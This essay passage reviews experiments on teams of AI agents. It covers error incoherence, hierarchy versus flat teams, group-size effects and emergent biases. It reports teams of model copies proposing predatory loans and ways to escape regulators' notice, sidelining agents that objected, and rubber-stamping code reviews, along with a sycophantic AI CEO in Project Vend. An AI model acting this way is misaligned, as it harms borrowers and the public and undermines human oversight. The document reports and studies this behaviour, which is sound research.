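A firm could test Hanson's claim about contracts by running two divisions on copies of the same model. Copies in the first division would share a goal and all the firm's information, while copies in the second would have separate budgets and trade with each other. The result would support Shulman and Patel if the first division did better and kept its lead as both grew from ten copies to ten thousand. It would support Hanson if the lead shrank with size, or if the first division worked well only after the firm gave it budgets and contracts too.

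Merging needs a longer test than the one Liang and colleagues ran. A firm could have copies work in different jobs for several months, then merge them and test the merged model for skill and loyalty. Patel's account is right only if the merged model keeps most of what the copies learned and still passes the original loyalty tests. If merged models regularly lost those skills or failed those tests, firms would have to keep separate specialists and manage the differences between them.

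The behaviour of AI-run companies would also provide evidence. If they stopped paying for internal audits and grew far larger than today's largest companies without losing efficiency, differences in values had probably done much to limit the growth of human firms. Hanson's doubts would apply to AI as well as to emulations if companies staffed entirely by copies of one model still kept auditors, departmental budgets and internal prices.

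## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Nobody has yet staffed a large company with copies of one AI, so Shulman, Patel and Hanson can't settle their dispute by studying such a company. But researchers have built many small teams of language models and measured how well they work and which tasks they will carry out. Most of these teams consist of copies of one model with different instructions. Although the copies have the same training and no disputes over pay, they still need a way to divide the work, check it and reach a conclusion.

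### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A team's consistency depends partly on the consistency of its members. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same question differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues, used this variation to study what kinds of mistakes models make. A model that makes the same mistake in every run may be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, while mistakes that change from run to run look more like accidents.

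Statisticians separate the two with a standard formula. Suppose a model estimates the same number many times. Its bias is the gap between its average answer and the right one. Its variance is the average squared gap between its individual answers and their average. Then

average squared error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. In the table, three models estimate a number whose true value is 100.

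| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

A model that always answers 110 when the correct answer is 100 is as inaccurate as one that alternates between 90 and 110, but a user could correct the first model by subtracting 10 from every answer.

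Hägele and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. They used versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice answers and computer programs. The models were more incoherent on questions that made them reason for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

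This comparison shows that the difficulty of the question can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. One result supports this possibility, since most models made slightly more consistent errors when the researchers gave them a larger budget for reasoning.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In one model family, errors became more consistent with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their consistency stayed the same or fell.

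Averaging several answers helped much more. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. For the model that answers 100 or 120, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 100 to 10 and the error from 200 to 110. Incoherence would fall from 0.5 to 0.09, but the average would still be about 10 too high. Averaging more answers can't remove this bias, just as adding copies of one AI can't remove the errors they share.

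A firm can average ten estimates of what a factory will cost, but not ten emails it has already sent. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect averaging to be impractical for most AI agents that act in the world. They also point out that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

### What a share of error leaves out

The study drew sharp criticism because it suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay published soon afterwards, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model hardly ever errs, but its incoherence score is almost 1 because nearly all its error is variance. That score is no evidence that the model would be bad at pursuing a harmful goal if it had one. Conversely,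 a broken program that always gives the same answer scores 0.

The measure also depends on which outcome the researchers record. For example, a burglar who tries a different window every night is unpredictable if they record which window he tries, but predictable if they record whether he tries to get into the house.

The essay also objects to one of the study's experiments, in which small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The essay argues that the smallest models were biased because they couldn't do the task, not because they had a different goal.

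A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that the study measured only whether errors are consistent across repeated answers. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they could measure this only on tasks with a known right answer, which excludes open-ended and hidden goals.

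Another reader in the same discussion distinguished between how well a system's parts work together, relative to how well they could, and how much they can accomplish together. By the first standard, Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can now do far more. The Hot Mess study measures neither. Its finding about long tasks holds despite the criticism, and even according to the critical essay, the paper could have reported it fairly. The finding gives anyone running AI agents on long jobs a reason to check the work at several points, not just at the end.

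### A company hierarchy and a queue

Two studies from spring 2026 seem to conflict on how to arrange such checks. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) organized language models like a company. Agents acting as chief executive, technology chief and operations chief plan the work. A drafter then writes an answer and a reviewer checks it, with help from a specialist if necessary. Finally, one agent settles the answer and another checks its format. For comparison, nearly the same agents worked as equals in a shared discussion, and a single model answered alone.

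Wang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions about written texts. The hierarchy beat the single model in all nine comparisons and the team of equals in seven. It used 46 to 79 percent less text than the team of equals, but 4 to 22 times as much as the single model.

One of the tests includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and the right response is to say so. The single models never did this, and the teams of equals did it at most 3 percent of the time. In its standard setting, the hierarchy did it 19 to 37 percent of the time, depending on the model. Layers of review apparently gave the team more chances to stop an unfounded answer, just as a second approval helps a firm reject bad projects. Some of the hierarchy's advantage may also come from having an agent whose job was to produce the final answer in the required form. Two of the tests score answers by the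 words they share with the correct one, which penalizes a long answer even if it is right.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion after more than 20,000 test runs. The tasks were fictional business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, and another AI model scored the results from 0.25 to 1. The table lists four procedures in order of score.

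| Procedure | What an agent knows when it starts work | GPT-4.1 mini, 8 agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, agents choose their own roles | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| A coordinator assigns all roles | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Agents announce their intentions, then decide | What the others intend to do | 0.510 | – |
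| All agents choose at the same time | Who did what in earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

The freest procedure in the study did worst, although the study's title suggests that freedom worked best. Under that procedure, agents couldn't see one another's choices, so they often duplicated work, like Hanson's ten copies that all start on the same job. The procedure that did best let agents choose their roles, or do nothing, but fixed the order in which they worked.

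The word "hierarchy" also describes different arrangements in the two studies. Dochkina's coordinator had to plan everything before work started, and the other agents then worked in parallel without seeing each other's results. In OrgAgent, a reviewer reads a finished draft, and then another agent settles the answer. The winning teams in both studies therefore passed finished work along in a fixed order, much as human organizations do when one official takes over a file from another.

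Differences between models explain some of the rest. In a smaller test by Dochkina, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when its copies chose their own roles (0.594 against 0.574), while a weaker model, GLM-5, did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Wang and colleagues mostly used small models, which may need more guidance. But their smallest model did better as a team of equals on one of the three tests, so weak models don't always benefit from a hierarchy.

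Neither study can show that hierarchy itself caused the difference. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) points out that such comparisons usually change the whole system at once, including the prompts, roles and tools. A better test would change only one part of the system, such as the manager's power to send work back.

### Sixteen agents and a hidden flag

A firm that uses AI can add a hundred agents as easily as ten, so the effect of team size matters more for AI agents than for people. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a hidden flag and let the agents exchange messages in pairs to work out which country's flag it was. With copies of GPT-4o, accuracy rose as the team grew to 16 agents, was about the same with 32, and fell with 64 and 128.

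In one example, the hidden flag was French. A white and red piece from its right-hand side could just as well come from the flag of Peru, which is red, white and red. Four agents didn't have enough evidence between them. Sixteen agreed on France, but 64 split between France and Peru. Adding an agent can add evidence for the right country or support for a plausible wrong one. In general, larger groups were less likely to agree on a wrong country and more likely to end up divided.

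The agents in the flag game talk before they decide, unlike the independent reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model, so a few mistaken agents can persuade others. The game resembles the experiment in which people chose a student president when each knew only part of the facts, but in the flag game the researchers can give the same piece of flag to a different agent and see what changes.

The agents' instructions changed the results considerably. When every agent could see all the others' current guesses, better advice about how to weigh those guesses raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.81. But when agents talked in pairs, those told to rely heavily on their colleagues did worse than those given more moderate advice. Teams that mixed GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 beat teams made up of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate but made different kinds of errors, so they could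 correct each other.

NTT Research, the company behind the study, stresses in Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* that the number 16 applies only to this task, model and way of communicating. Dochkina found no change in quality between 64 and 256 agents on simple tasks, though the larger teams cost several times as much. At 256, about 45 percent of the agents had chosen to do nothing, which may have reduced the confusion.

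Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported similar problems in January 2026, when it described running hundreds of coding agents on one project. At first the agents were equals that claimed tasks in a shared file, and each could lock the file while using it. They often held the locks for too long, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. With nobody in charge, they also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then had some agents plan the work, others carry it out without consulting one another, and a judge decide after each round whether to continue. It also tried adding an agent to combine the pieces and check their quality, but dropped it because the others had to wait for it. This is a company's account of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but few other accounts describe work on this scale.

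In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues attribute failures to unclear specifications, poor coordination and weak checking of finished work. These problems are also familiar in human organizations. Agents that share a goal can still misunderstand the task, so a team made of copies of one loyal worker would still need clear job descriptions.

### Teams that cut ethical corners

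A team can also work well and do something that each of its members would probably refuse to do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving the same tasks to a single model and to a team of its copies. They call a team an AI organization if its members have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

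Ten of their twelve tasks are requests to a consulting firm, each based on a real case in which an American federal agency took action against a company. For example, a regional bank asks how to earn more from consumer loans. The lender Countrywide Financial had done this by discriminating against some borrowers, and it paid more than $300 million in penalties. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern email one another and produce a proposal.

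In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among coders, who approve one another's work. One team builds a system that recommends news articles, using data in which false stories attract more readers. The other builds a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, so a system can save money by missing cases.

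An AI grader scored the consulting proposals for business value. It also scored their ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The researchers scored the two programs by running them on new data. On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than the single model on the business goal and worse on ethics.

In Shen and colleagues' bank case, the single model identified people with poor credit as the most profitable customers, but called targeting them predatory and proposed programs to improve customers' finances instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It also planned how to attract less attention from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single model scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, while the team scored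 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

Across the consulting tasks, the single model's ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the team's on the seven-point scale. The gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out refusals, which get a perfect ethics score and were more common among single models. For a request to increase sales of painkillers, for instance, the single model's proposals averaged 5.16 and the team's 3.42.

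The AI grader might also have been rewarding cautious wording. To check, the researchers had crowdworkers rate 74 of the proposals by what each would do if carried out, without telling them where the proposals came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the teams 0.38 and the single models 0.72. The AI grader gave them 0.42 and 0.85, so it somewhat exaggerated a gap that the human raters also found. The crowdworkers were not specialists in ethics or law.

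The researchers designed the programming tasks so that nobody could do best on both goals. A team that is better at attracting readers will therefore recommend more false stories, even if it gives the truth as much weight as a single model does. The consulting tasks are better evidence of a change in values, because the researchers could read the agents' emails.

### How a team loses its scruples

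The emails and other records suggest two causes. One is that dividing the work left most agents without a reason to consider the whole problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that searched the web or projected profits did their tasks without raising any. A single model had to think about the entire proposal and always considered its ethics. The news task shows the same effect in the finished programs. Single models combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 attempts, while teams relied on the predictions alone in 37 of 50.

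The division of work that Herbert Simon described can have the same drawback in human organizations. A bank officer who only checks payslips won't ask whether the loan will ruin the borrower, unless the bank makes that part of the job. The AI managers passed on the client's goal in their instructions but left out the ethical limits. Each copy would probably have respected those limits if it had seen the whole task.

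The other cause was that agents who noticed a problem failed to stop it. In the consulting teams, colleagues ignored emails from these agents and then left the agents out of later ones. If an agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it, so the final proposal seldom included a refusal. In one news team, a coder designed a strategy that maximized false stories and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved whatever passed.

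A second approval can stop bad projects only if the second reviewer judges them. Here, each agent could assume that ethics was another agent's responsibility, as people also do. Wells Fargo's investigators also could not stop the sales practices they reported. But a human employee who is excluded from a project can still go to a regulator or a newspaper, whereas these agents could only send emails to colleagues who had stopped reading them.

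Team structure had little effect on business and ethics scores. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consulting teams of three to sixteen agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and teams that communicated through a central agent. Hierarchies and central agents slightly lowered both scores. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a larger effect.

### What a better model changed

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows a team's average score minus a single model's.

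| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

The ethics gap almost disappeared in consulting and in the sepsis task. So did the teams' business advantage, which suggests that much of it had come from doing things the single model wouldn't do. In the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap between the team and the single model stayed the same. Training individual models better can therefore make a team safer, but how much safer depends on the task.

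Results for other models were also mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's GPT models showed little or no gap, but this is only partly reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so a team had less room to do worse. Teams of GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format and were less effective than the single model. The researchers also graded GPT models against OpenAI's published principles and found differences between teams and single models in only some of the tasks.

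All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), looked for ways to make a team behave like the single model. It concludes that agents need to be aware of the whole system's safety goals and have the authority to pursue them. This fits the emails well, since the web searchers and profit forecasters were unaware of those goals and the agents who objected lacked the authority to act on them. The study also warns that a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another, as the news results for Opus 4.5 had already suggested.

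### Preferences that appear only in a crowd

Groups of AI agents can develop preferences that their members don't have, even when nobody gives them a job to divide. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and the rules didn't require the whole group to agree. Nearly all groups still eventually settled on one word.

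The researchers chose pairs of words that often reveal social bias. They measured how likely each of four models was to pick a word after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than anyone could afford to run directly. The groups did three different things with their members' preferences:

- They magnified some. A model that slightly favoured a word when alone could settle on it almost every time in a group.
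- They created others. GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African" at the start, but groups of three settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, groups of ten 72 percent, groups of a hundred 98 percent and groups of a thousand always.
- They reversed a few. Meta's Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Agents that start out neutral between two words can develop a preference because remembering one word affects their choices more than remembering the other. Suppose an agent with no memory picks each word half the time, but an agent that has met both words the same number of times picks "African" 55 percent of the time. On average, encounters then make "African" slightly more common in the agents' memories, which makes them pick it more. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can still lead everyone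 to settle on the other word. In a large group, these chance effects average out, so the agents settle on "African".

The large groups are more coherent than the small ones by the usual standard, since they make the same choice every time. They also fit List and Pettit's idea of a group with its own view better than most committees do, because asking each agent for its first choice would not be enough to predict the group's. But nobody designed a procedure to produce that view, and the agents have no way to notice it and ask whether it makes sense.

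Size had the opposite effect in the flag game, where large groups split. The agents there had different pieces of evidence, so each camp had some support for its answer. In the word game no answer is correct, and an agent gains only by agreeing with others. Even so, a few large groups of Llama agents never agreed on a word, for instance when choosing between "old" and "young". Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a difference between the group's choice and its members' preferences, not a conflict with human values. Their result still suggests that testing a model in a team of ten may not show how ten thousand copies will behave together.

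### Which human devices carried over

Written procedures seem to have carried over best. Weber would have expected this, since procedures make up for an official's forgetfulness. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. It did badly at first, partly because it gave customers discounts whenever they asked. For a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper better records of its costs and customers, a set of procedures and an AI chief executive. One of the most useful changes was a rule that the shopkeeper had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

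The chief executive was much less useful. It was supposed to impose financial discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Like the shopkeeper, it was a Claude model, so it probably had the same tendency to please. A manager can't correct mistakes that it also makes, which is a problem for Patel's firm of copied managers.

A manager made from a different or stronger model may do better. In one version of the flag game, a manager that saw no part of the flag had to decide from the other agents' reports. Pavlova and Tanaka found that, with the same agents reporting, GPT-5.4 was right 57 percent of the time as manager and GPT-4o about 48 percent.

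Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, made different members of a team of agents "accountable" for its work. This changed the results only when the finished work passed through the accountable agent, because a different model was then doing part of the job. The best choice of accountable agent also varied from one family of models to another. By contrast, a human manager who is accountable for a project has a reason to check it even if nobody sends it over, since the manager could miss a promotion if it fails.

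Nothing in these experiments replaces that reason. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) treats employment contracts in firms as the counterpart of the reward functions that designers give AI agents. Developers apply most such rewards during training, before the team exists. In Shen and colleagues' study, the consulting agents had nothing to lose by ignoring a colleague's warning, and the agent that gave the warning couldn't offer them anything for listening. These experiments therefore provide less evidence about pay and careers than about the other devices that human organizations use.

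Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested mutual supervision in teams of four agents playing a cooking game. One agent in each team misbehaved, for example by promising one thing in the chat and doing another. Over 720 games, teams coped better when a single message identified both the agent at fault and what it was doing wrong; noticing the problem was not enough. Heo and colleagues recommend vigilance aimed at particular kinds of misbehaviour rather than making every agent more suspicious.

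A firm that uses AI may not need a team of agents for every job. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of combining models, including voting and debate, with the best single model on each of five tests, and none of them beat it. They used only ten questions per test, and on some tests the single model got every question right, so no combination could have done better. But on arithmetic problems, where there was room to improve, voting got 60 percent right and the best model alone got 90. A human firm needs many employees because one person can do only so much in a day, but a firm that uses AI has to judge for each job whether dividing it will gain more in speed and checking than it loses when no agent sees the whole.
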